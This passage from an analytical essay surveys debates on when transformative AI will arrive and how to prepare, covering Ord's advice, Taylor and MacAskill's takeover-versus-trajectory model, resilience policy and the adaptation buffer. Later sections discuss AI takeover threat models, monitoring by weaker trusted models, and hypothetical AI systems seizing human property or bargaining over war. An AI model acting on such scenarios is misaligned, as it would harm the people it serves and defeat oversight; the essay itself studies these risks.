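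Ord draws his examples mostly from his own life. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to help people in poor countries. Within about five years of Ord first having the idea, dozens of people were working on it, and after 17 years it had more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe told him about a new field called AI governance, Ord had to ask what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Ord wasn't sure he should write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. Many people working on those threats have since told him that the book inspired them.

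These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but they are a poor guide to the average slow project, because Ord chose successes and many organisations and movements never grow beyond their founders. Projects that grow by recruiting people also do most of their good late. If transformative AI had arrived five years after Ord first thought of Giving What We Can, the project would have reached dozens of people instead of thousands. A movement therefore loses more than a book if AI arrives early, because a book may do much of its good soon after it comes out. AI governance is more encouraging because it became useful to governments within ten years, and on Ord's forecast a field founded now has about a 60% chance of having that long.

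### Plans that don't depend on today's leaders

By 2035 the basic design of AI may have changed along with the companies and politicians in charge. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only about nine years old. Ord draws several pieces of advice from this in the Forethought essay:

- Be more open to plans that couldn't work in today's world.
- Be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world.
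- Be less ready to compromise your values to please the people who now run governments and AI companies.
- Avoid claims that will make you look discredited if AI takes a long time.
- Spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. He also worried about companies giving up their principles to please whoever is in power, and about safety advocates doing the same to please the leading companies. Such compromises may achieve very little, since those officials and companies may no longer matter by the time transformative AI arrives.

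Ord's advice conflicts with LintzA's, which was to write policies that Trump's allies could support. Someone trying to pass a law in 2027 needs the votes of people now in office and has to follow the news closely. Anyone who wasn't paying attention in June 2026 would have missed the chance to influence the Commerce Department's 18-day order against Anthropic. Ord's advice suits people whose work will produce results in the 2030s or later better.

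The warning about credibility applies to everyone, because a failed prediction can hurt people who never made it. Ord thinks most people who hear a single year treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects this to cause trouble in 2027, because *AI 2027* presented its scenario as an illustration but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo now actually expects superintelligence in 2027, so an uneventful year would be even harder to explain away.

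Keeping quiet is also risky. If transformative AI does arrive in 2028, people who toned down their warnings to protect their reputations will have missed the last chance to use those reputations. Giving a range reduces the conflict between warning people now and staying credible later. A forecaster can tell a minister that transformative AI might arrive before 2030 and might also take until the 2040s. This is an honest summary of a broad forecast, and it won't be false if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030.

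### Covering every date by dividing the work

Ord wants the community as a whole to prepare for every date, with people specialising according to what they can do. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted the time it could have spent building. The town needs both, and different people can work on each.

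Specialising makes sense because many slow projects are worth little until somebody finishes them. A researcher who divides her week between testing this year's models and founding a new field may do both badly. People who can already help should usually keep helping, as Delaney also suggests, but a civil servant with a good chance of running a department in ten years shouldn't give up that chance just because advanced AI might arrive first.

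Ord objects for the same reason to advice that everybody do only work that pays off within 12 months. Someone in another profession might need a year of study before starting in AI policy, and such a rule would discourage her from switching. Wiblin said he had never heard anyone go that far, and he suspected that people who say similar things are exasperated by how little urgency they see elsewhere. Ord agreed that the advice might help as a nudge if too many people were choosing slow projects.

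Nobody assigns people the dates they should prepare for, so they may all choose the one that seems most urgent. Ord therefore addresses part of the Forethought essay to funders, career advisers and people who build movements, who can look at the whole range of work, identify the gaps and steer people towards them.

### Where the effort goes now

Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, and he told 80,000 Hours that this is a bigger mistake than any the safety community is making. Wiblin added that some officials expect AI soon, or at least think it possible, but that this seems to have almost no effect on what their governments do.

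Ord thinks the people already working on AI safety may have gone too far the other way, because they are hedging strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He bases this on seeing many more appeals for work on very early dates than on late ones. In the Forethought essay he admits that he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the community is working on.

The newsletter of 80,000 Hours (2026) fits his impression. In October, Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to ask whether their project was their best chance of delaying AI's self-improvement or keeping it safe, and to move immediately if it wasn't. The last headline of November was a call to spend 2027 working on AI safety. None of the dozen headlines between late September and the end of November was about preparing for the 2040s. But this is one organisation's newsletter in an eventful autumn, and what it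 urged people to do may differ from what they were doing.

Some critics of Ord's essay believe that the safety community prepares too little even for early arrival. They say that research on problems other than alignment often takes years to influence policy, yet researchers almost never explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived very soon. The community could be making urgent appeals while many of its researchers still work as if there were plenty of time.

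Counting grants or staff by when their work is expected to be useful would provide better evidence than either impression, but many projects would be hard to classify. A doctoral student who studies deception in current models may produce a useful test next year and lead a research group in 2036. Until someone attempts such a count, Ord's claim about governments is more secure than his claim about the safety community, because even people who dispute the second tend to accept the first.

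### Replies from people who expect AI soon

Many people who expect AI soon accept that forecasts should be wide but still think most of the safety community should work on early dates. Some of them give full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. On those numbers, a five-year project keeps only half its value. To be as worthwhile as a single one-year project, it needs to do about 1.8 times as much good, compared with 1.2 times on Ord's forecast. This higher threshold would still rule out few of the projects Ord has in mind, if they are as good as he thinks.

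The larger disagreement is about leverage. Besides the reasons Delaney gives, people who favour early dates argue that a near deadline makes them think more concretely and so avoid some common errors of judgement. They also argue that work for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work for late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If they are right, preparing for early dates is the safer choice for anyone unsure.

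Some work that prepares for AGI to arrive early does harm if it arrives late. A company that expects AGI within two years may decide to build the most advanced models itself so that a careful developer is in the lead, which speeds up the race it fears. Advocates who stake their reputations on AGI arriving in 2027 may have less influence in 2035. The argument that early work remains useful applies well to testing models and improving security, which carry much less of this risk, but only weakly to public predictions and racing.

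Forecasters who expect AI soon also question how far they should defer to those who disagree. Many have already accounted for other experts' opinions, so adjusting again would count those opinions twice. Deferring can raise the probability of very early arrival, because some other experts expect AI even sooner. Someone who defers to both earlier and later forecasts ends up with a wider forecast and a somewhat later median, but may have to prepare for 2027 just as seriously as before.

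Another objection is that Ord's deadline is vague. The Forethought essay offers three possible signs of transformative AI, which are the ability to take over, a doubled pace of progress, and half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, and these could happen years apart. Ord accepts the vagueness because he wants a deadline for safety work. A precise threshold, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to check, but planners would still have to guess how long before or after it the danger comes. His 80% for a book therefore applies to work meant to prevent a takeover, and a book about mass unemployment might have a different deadline.

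## The case that a later date changes which problems deserve most work

Delaney and Ord mostly treat AI safety as one problem when they ask which arrival dates to prepare for. In Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill say they think the best date to prepare for depends on the problem. In their view, people trying to stop AI from taking over should mostly prepare for it to arrive within about ten years, while people trying to make the future go well in other ways should mostly prepare for it to arrive later.

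### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Work has takeover impact if it lowers the risk of an AI takeover. This impact equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Work has trajectory impact if it makes a future without a takeover better, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. This impact equals the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

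Let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids a takeover, and *K* the value of the future if it does. *K* runs from 0, for a future no better than a takeover, to 1, for the best future anyone could achieve. If Δ means the change that a piece of work makes, then:

**Takeover impact = ΔP × K**

**Trajectory impact = P × ΔK**

Suppose *P* is 60% and *K* is 0.3. Lowering the risk of takeover by two percentage points adds 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006. Raising *K* from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.6 × 0.01, which is also 0.006.

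Some work does both. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, has a formula for the total, in which 0 marks the values without the work and 1 the values with it:

**v = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

This is *v(t)* from the earlier project formula, calculated for one arrival date. The second part uses *P₁* because work that makes a takeover less likely also raises the chance that people will enjoy the better future.

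All these quantities depend on when AI arrives. The case for early dates is mostly about *ΔP*, since its supporters think a few people can reduce the risk most when the world is least prepared. Taylor and MacAskill object that this leaves out *K*. Preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth less if the survivors would probably end up under a dictatorship.

### How waiting could raise or lower the value of the future

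If advanced AI arrives late, Forethought expects a slower takeoff, which would give institutions more warning and more help from AI workers. Taylor and MacAskill think this matters most for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as wars and pandemics, and less for the slow corruption of people's values.

Arrival in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would also give science, philosophy and the design of institutions 8 or 18 more years to progress. Officials used to working with AI might make better decisions with it, but propagandists and people seeking biological weapons would have it too. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect wider adoption to do more good than harm.

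However, China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence if AI arrives late. A longer wait also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could wreck civilisation. Early AI may help people design pathogens before later AI helps to stop them, and great powers may be especially likely to fight just before one of them gains a decisive lead. Superintelligence could end the danger of war by making one country too strong to challenge, or by helping several countries agree on how to share power. If so, a shorter wait for it would be safer.

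The link between late arrival and slow takeoff is uncertain. The simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also tend to produce a faster takeoff when AI arrives early, but Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, wasn't sure this was right. Part of him thought a late takeoff should be extremely fast. Companies would have a vast amount of computing power by then, and the first methods to reach the critical level would use it inefficiently, so AI would have a lot of room to improve them. In that case institutions would have less warning in 2045 than in 2027, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect a better future if AI arrives late.

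### The estimate for 2027, 2035 and 2045

To put numbers on *K*, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a "near-best" future if AI took over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed no AI takeover and multiplied the probabilities of four things going well over roughly the next century, each conditional on the ones before it:

- Humanity avoids extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.
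- It avoids other catastrophes, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic.
- Enough of the people with power have good-enough values, meaning values that careful reflection would turn into near-best ones.
- Those people don't fix their values too early, fall for corrupting ideas, or fail to strike bargains with people who want something different.

They had no strong view on how the chance of a near-best future after all four would vary by date, so they set it to 1 for every date.

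| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
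| **K as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **K recomputed** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Either Taylor's published figure for 2045 or one of the four probabilities printed above it is wrong, because the probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Rounding can't explain the gap, since taking half a percentage point off all four would still leave 0.152. Forethought reports that, on her figures, the future is worth 1.93 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2045. The corrected ratio is 1.75. MacAskill's figure for 2045 is also slightly off, and correcting it raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. Taylor and MacAskill therefore agree more closely than the published ratios suggest, and both still value the future more if AI arrives in 2035.

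The risk of a coup is the main factor lowering Taylor's 2027 figure. If the United States gains a decisive advantage over all its rivals, she puts that risk at about 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Her 2045 figures are lowered mainly by China's growing influence.

Taylor's figures for *K* are about four to five times MacAskill's. Most of the difference comes from the row on values, where he gives some weight to the idea that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (roughly, the view that people should do whatever is best for everyone's wellbeing) would qualify. This disagreement hardly affects the choice between dates, because dividing *K* by four at every date leaves the ratios unchanged.

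### Which guesses decide the order

Taylor says her numbers in three of the four rows are guesses she can't fully explain. Both authors first expected the future to be better if AI arrived late, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put 2027 first. They care more about including *K* in the calculation than about the values they found for it.

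The next table shows how much one probability would have to rise, with everything else fixed, to reverse each part of the order. For each author, it uses the row that needs the smallest rise.

| Author | Change in the order | Probability that has to rise | Estimate | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 2027 catches 2035 | No failure of reflection or bargaining, 2027 | 50% | 65% |
| Taylor | 2045 catches 2027 | No failure of reflection or bargaining, 2045 | 40% | 54% |
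| Taylor | 2045 catches 2035 | No failure of reflection or bargaining, 2045 | 40% | 70% |
| MacAskill | 2027 catches 2035 | Good-enough values, 2027 | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| MacAskill | 2045 catches 2027 | Good-enough values, 2045 | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| MacAskill | 2045 catches 2035 | Good-enough values, 2045 | 13.7% | 22.2% |

MacAskill ranks 2045 last by only half a percentage point, so his estimate gives no real reason to prefer 2027 to 2045. Taylor's gap between the two dates is larger, but it depends on the row about reflection and bargaining, the only one where she and MacAskill order the dates differently. MacAskill thinks reflection would go better in 2045 than in 2027, while Taylor thinks it would go worse. If her figure rose in the same proportion as his, it would be 58% in 2045 instead of 40%, and she would rank 2045 above 2027. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this row.

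2035's first-place ranking is harder to overturn, but the change needed to do so, 9 or 15 points, is not large for guesses about the moral character of a future civilisation.

War and pandemics hardly affect the result. Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding them falls by only two percentage points between 2027 and 2045, or about 0.1% of extra risk per year of waiting, after allowing for better defences. If each year added 1% instead, Taylor's *K* for 2045 would fall from 0.157 to about 0.13, and the order of the dates would not change. The extra risk would have to be about 3.4% a year for 2027 to overtake 2035.

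The assumption that only a near-best future counts matters much more. Under it, a free, peaceful and prosperous world that stops well short of the best possible future scores the same as human extinction. To illustrate, suppose every future without a takeover is worth at least half as much as a near-best one, which is too generous because some of those futures include extinction. Taylor's *K* would then be about 0.61 for 2027, 0.64 for 2035 and 0.58 for 2045. The best date would be only 10% better than the worst, and almost any difference between dates in how much people could reduce the risk of takeover would outweigh that gap.

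### Which country leads by 2045, and how much it matters

Taylor estimates that China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country is 10% if AI arrives in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She puts the United States' chance at 85%, 55% and 35% for the same years. Taylor and MacAskill both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China dominates. MacAskill puts it at 10–20% if the United States does.

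Forethought gives two reasons to expect China to gain ground. China may learn to make advanced chips without foreign help, and a late intelligence explosion would probably depend more on building factories, which China may be able to do faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China hopes to catch up in chip production in about ten years. Until then, it plans to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to stay only one or two years behind in AI, instead of four or five. If the plan works, the United States will lose its chip advantage by the mid-2030s.

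China might not need equally good chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that data centres will move to wherever chips and electricity together cost least. A chip that is a quarter as efficient can still be the better choice for running trained models if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. Unless Western countries close that gap in power prices, China would end up with more of the data centres. The argument is weaker for training new models, where a company can lose its lead through delays.

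These arguments assume that chips, power and factories will determine who leads. If new ideas matter more, an extra decade of Chinese construction would make less difference, and the country with the best researchers might keep its lead. The forecast for 2045 therefore depends partly on how AI will be made. An even chance for each country is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on any trend that runs for 20 years.

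A Chinese lead would not necessarily make the future much worse. In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a non-American who supports an American lead expects that most people would have fairly good lives if the Chinese Communist Party controlled the most advanced AI. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech, and superintelligent planners could avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He admits that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, even when secure.

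He mainly worries that such a future would miss most of what was possible. He thinks moral progress needs open argument between people with different values, and that one-party rule would prevent it. This is also why Chinese dominance lowers *K* so much. If a fairly good life for nearly everyone counted toward *K*, China's lead would lower it by much less. He blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy. By 2045, the system could have changed in either country.

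He also expects a Chinese lead to make an AI takeover more likely, because fewer people in China work on preventing one and the lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. That would lower *P* as well as *K*. The effect would be weaker if China ran a single state project whose developers didn't have to race each other.

Readers of the essay disputed its preference for the United States. One was torn but leaned slightly towards a future led by China, saying that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West, and worrying that Western groups might use AI to set up isolated societies with frightening rules. Other readers replied with a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. Online surveys are weak evidence of such beliefs, and weaker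 evidence of what a government would do with superintelligence. The more useful objection is that Western democracy may not survive the arrival of advanced AI, so planners shouldn't assume that an American lead protects pluralism.

If Chinese dominance carried no more risk of concentrated power than American dominance at the same date, Taylor's *K* would rise to about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045, leaving the order unchanged. If her estimate for good-enough values in 2045 also rose to its 2035 level of 65%, *K* for 2045 would be 0.23, above 2027 but still below 2035. Her assumptions about China therefore affect which date ranks last, but 2035 ranks first even without them.

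### Who should prepare for which date

For people working to prevent a takeover, *K* determines how much more effective work aimed at 2027 must be than work aimed at 2035. To do as much good, it must reduce the risk by about 30% more by Taylor's figures, and about 55% more by MacAskill's. A researcher who could cut the risk in 2035 by one percentage point should therefore aim at 2027 only if she could cut that year's risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.6 points, depending on whose figures she uses.

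Forethought's advice that experienced researchers and policymakers should focus on 2027 assumes that they would pass this test. If AI arrives later, governments and other funders will probably spend more on the problem, which would leave less risk for any one person to remove. The advice dates from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By late 2026, only people whose work can affect AI companies or governments within about a year can usefully follow it.

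Funders are less likely to pass the test. They would have more time to find good projects, and in a slow takeoff around 2035 they might also be able to pay for AI systems that do research and are still under human control. Once an AI can do a job, a funder can pay for thousands of equally skilled copies with no recruitment costs, so money could buy far more safety research than it can now. But much of the safety community's wealth is invested in today's leading AI companies. Those shares will probably be worth most if AI arrives early, when the money is hardest to spend well, and they could lose much of their value if investors lose patience or other companies take the lead before 2035.

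Both groups also have to consider how likely each date is. If a funder thinks arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival in 2027, the early work would need to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much, rather than 1.3 to 1.6 times.

The threshold is small compared with the effect of a person's views on survival. In the earlier example, a small push did about five times as much good early as late for the optimist, and the reverse for the pessimist. No ratio of *K* in the note comes close to five. Including *K* can settle a close decision about preventing takeover, but it is unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views about the danger.

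For people trying to improve a future without a takeover, the important factor is *P*. Forethought expects *P* to be higher if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on safety, other sciences will have advanced, and takeoff will probably be slower. Many of the best control methods rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these methods work less well if AI improves too quickly. The main reason to doubt that a later date raises *P* is that today's AI may be unusually safe. Current models learn a lot about human values from human writing, whereas a later kind of AI might learn mostly by winning games or completing tasks.

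Taylor and MacAskill can't tell whether *ΔK* would be larger or smaller at later dates. People have studied some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth for only a few years, so better ways to prevent them may emerge. But safety researchers would probably have less influence in 2045. Many of them now work at or with the leading American companies, whose managers sometimes take up unusual concerns such as whether AI can suffer. They would find it harder to reach the leaders of a government project, especially one in Beijing. Taylor and MacAskill still tentatively recommend 2045, because they see no clear reason for *ΔK* to fall far enough to cancel the rise in *P*.

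Loss of influence could be such a reason. The optimist puts *P* at 50% if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late, which is 1.9 times as high. But her work might matter only if the United States wins the race, and MacAskill puts the chance of that at 95% for 2027 and 50% for 2045. The chance that there is no takeover and her work still matters would then be 47.5% for both dates (0.50 × 0.95 for 2027 and 0.95 × 0.50 for 2045), so the later date would have no advantage. MacAskill puts the chance of a US win at 80% for 2035. If *P* for that year were halfway between her two figures, the combined chance would be 58%, and she should prepare for 2035 instead.

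The pessimist, who puts survival at 5% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late, would still do about five times as much good by preparing for 2045. Preparing for the later date is also still better for anyone whose work could influence a Chinese project as easily as an American one. For others, the case for 2045 is weaker than the case for 2035.

Some people who expect AI soon reject the advice more broadly. They doubt both that a large share of effort should go to improving futures without a takeover and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. How to divide effort between the two kinds of work depends on how much an extra researcher could change *P* or *K*, which the formulas don't show and Forethought doesn't estimate.

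## The case for letting institutions adapt as automation spreads

Some people who expect automation to spread gradually doubt that so much should depend on when transformative AI arrives. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to change society however fast its abilities improve, and they want governments to use that time to strengthen society's defences. Ege Erdil and his former Epoch AI colleagues Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett expect very fast economic growth once AI can do most work. They expect this to happen within existing markets and laws, and think detailed plans made now will be of little use by then.

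### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have its effects in stages. Those effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy, which can require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't cause an equally sudden change in how people work.

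Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

People are slow to apply AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put large numbers of half-trained cars on the road. In medicine, the software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,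 which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

Diffusion can also be slower than it looks. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

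These figures fit the theory, but they would look much the same if AI were about to take over AI research in 2027. Forethought's description of that year also has most industries outside software using little AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

The disagreement is sharpest over AI that improves itself. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to this, and that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles are outside the AI. Even with a better-designed model, progress would still depend on drug trials and on companies sharing knowledge that nobody has written down. They admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was giving this exception more prominence. In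 *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework was correct unless and until there was a discontinuity such as self-improving AI, and that people should take that possibility seriously. He still held that nothing a company achieved in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed measures invention, so it would refute this argument only if faster invention also shortened the other two stages.

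### Why they don't plan for a particular year

The *AI 2027* team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035 or 2045. The two decline, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules of the game, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for AI risk, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Much the same objection applies to a funder's probabilities for different AI arrival dates. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the policies' main assumptions are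 wrong.

This rule is better at eliminating bad choices than at ranking good ones. In the earlier choice between testing safeguards and training researchers, both projects pass because neither does harm at either date. A funder who can afford only one still has to judge which date is more likely.

### Resilience and its political problem

They recommend a policy of resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They group resilience measures into four kinds and believe three of them would help however AI develops.

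| Kind of measure | Examples | Would it help if superintelligence arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building capacity | Technical experts in government, research on risks, transparency rules for developers | Yes |
| Preparing specific defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
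| Spreading control | Competition, open release of models, several regulators instead of one | It might make superintelligence harder to control |

They also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in its own right. Researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, partly because the main incident database relies on news reports. More money for this research would help, as would studies designed jointly by researchers who disagree.

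The measures in the last row do depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a government that thinks superintelligence might arrive in 2028 has good reason to hold back.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. If most applications rely on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread across many computers in the 2000s.

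In May 2026 they listed three signs that a government measure is extraordinary. It acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making policy. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic a month later showed all three. As an example of such a measure failing, they cite the United States' restrictions on exporting encryption software. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

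The same Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. The American federal government is bad at these, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. People who disagree about AI's future agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had still seen no concrete federal action on them. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence. Twenty more years would give governments time to build these defences, but the recent record gives little reason to think they would use it.

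### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, also doubts that governments can keep dangerous abilities from spreading. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it, and a terrorist needs only a fixed level. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

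The delay between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability gives society time to prepare. Toner calls this the adaptation buffer. It can begin before the ability appears, if tests show clearly that it is coming:

**Length of buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning**

Toner's main example is AI that helps a novice create a known pathogen. OpenAI reported in the safety document for its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with this. Toner concluded that the buffer had already begun. Governments could use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve outbreak monitoring, and develop antivirals that work against many viruses. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

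Suppose a government needs three years to get every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. If it starts when the most advanced model is first able to help novices misuse that DNA, and freely available models catch up a year later, novices will have that help for two years while some suppliers still don't screen. If tests give a year's warning and developers delay the release of open versions by another year, the government has three years instead of one, which is enough time to get the screening in place. Toner supports both ways of gaining time, including limited restrictions on new models.

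The buffers may be getting too short for institutions to adapt. Toner wrote that what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan said in 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best. These are different measurements, but no government could finish most of the projects on Toner's list in a few months, so governments would need warning well before a new ability appeared.

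A late date for full automation doesn't lengthen the buffer for any particular danger. AI could help novices make pathogens in 2027 even if it can't do all remote work until 2045. Slower progress would probably help, though, by spacing the dangers out. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if it faces several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

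She limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have often had to adapt to people misusing powerful new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than they are. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

### AI inside existing law and trade

Erdil and Besiroglu are less worried than Toner about an AI takeover. In a 2025 interview with Patel, they rejected the idea that AI systems would build their own economy and use it against people, arguing that AI would do much better by using existing suppliers and markets than by starting again on an island. Barnett similarly told Erdil in a conversation that AI's main effects would come from doing ordinary work across the economy, such as manufacturing and maintenance, rather than from brilliant AI scientists in a data centre.

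This view requires AI's power to grow throughout the economy instead of inside one company, but it doesn't require a late date. In his conversation with Barnett, Erdil expected about 35 years to pass before the economy grew by more than 5% a year for several years running, while Barnett expected 10 to 15.

Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel disclosed that he had invested in it. They would profit if people came to see full automation as safe, so readers have reason to check their arguments carefully.

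Erdil expects AI to start as a small part of the workforce and eventually do almost all the work. Throughout, it would operate under laws and customs that help everyone cooperate, and breaking them would be costly. Suppose AI systems receive 99% of all income. Taking the rest from humans would raise the AI systems' income by only about 1%, so they would gain only if the conflict permanently destroyed less than 1% of output.

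But people may become less able to cause such losses as their share of income shrinks. If they no longer run power stations or serve in armies, AI systems might lose almost nothing by ignoring their property rights. Erdil's argument would then hold only if AI systems relied on the same laws in dealing with one another, and were deterred from robbing humans by the risk of weakening those laws.

Besiroglu adds that different goals aren't enough to cause a war. Research on conflict also points to other causes, such as each side misjudging the other's strength or treating a piece of land as sacred. Without such causes, both sides can avoid the losses of fighting by making a deal. Suppose the economy produces 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and humans have a 5% chance of winning what is left. On average, humans would get 4 units from a war and AI would get 76. Any deal that gives humans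 between 4 and 24 of the 100 units is better for both sides than fighting.

Such a deal could prevent a war and still leave humans badly off, with 4 units out of 100. Patel compared it to China's settlement with Britain in the Opium Wars, which may have been better than fighting on but was worse than never having dealt with the British Empire at all.

Fast growth would also put pressure on the laws that Erdil relies on. He and Besiroglu discuss growth of 30% a year, at which an economy becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow enough to give institutions decades to adapt. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, fast growth may be a long way off, but institutions will have to adapt very quickly once it starts.

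### What someone in the 1500s could have done for today

Besiroglu doubts that people can do much now about the world long after full automation. He borrows a question from the economist Robin Hanson about what someone in the 1500s could have done to improve today's world, by their own standards and knowing only what people knew then. Besiroglu sees no good answer. He thinks our position is even worse, because he expects far more change between now and when technology stops advancing than there has been since the 1500s.

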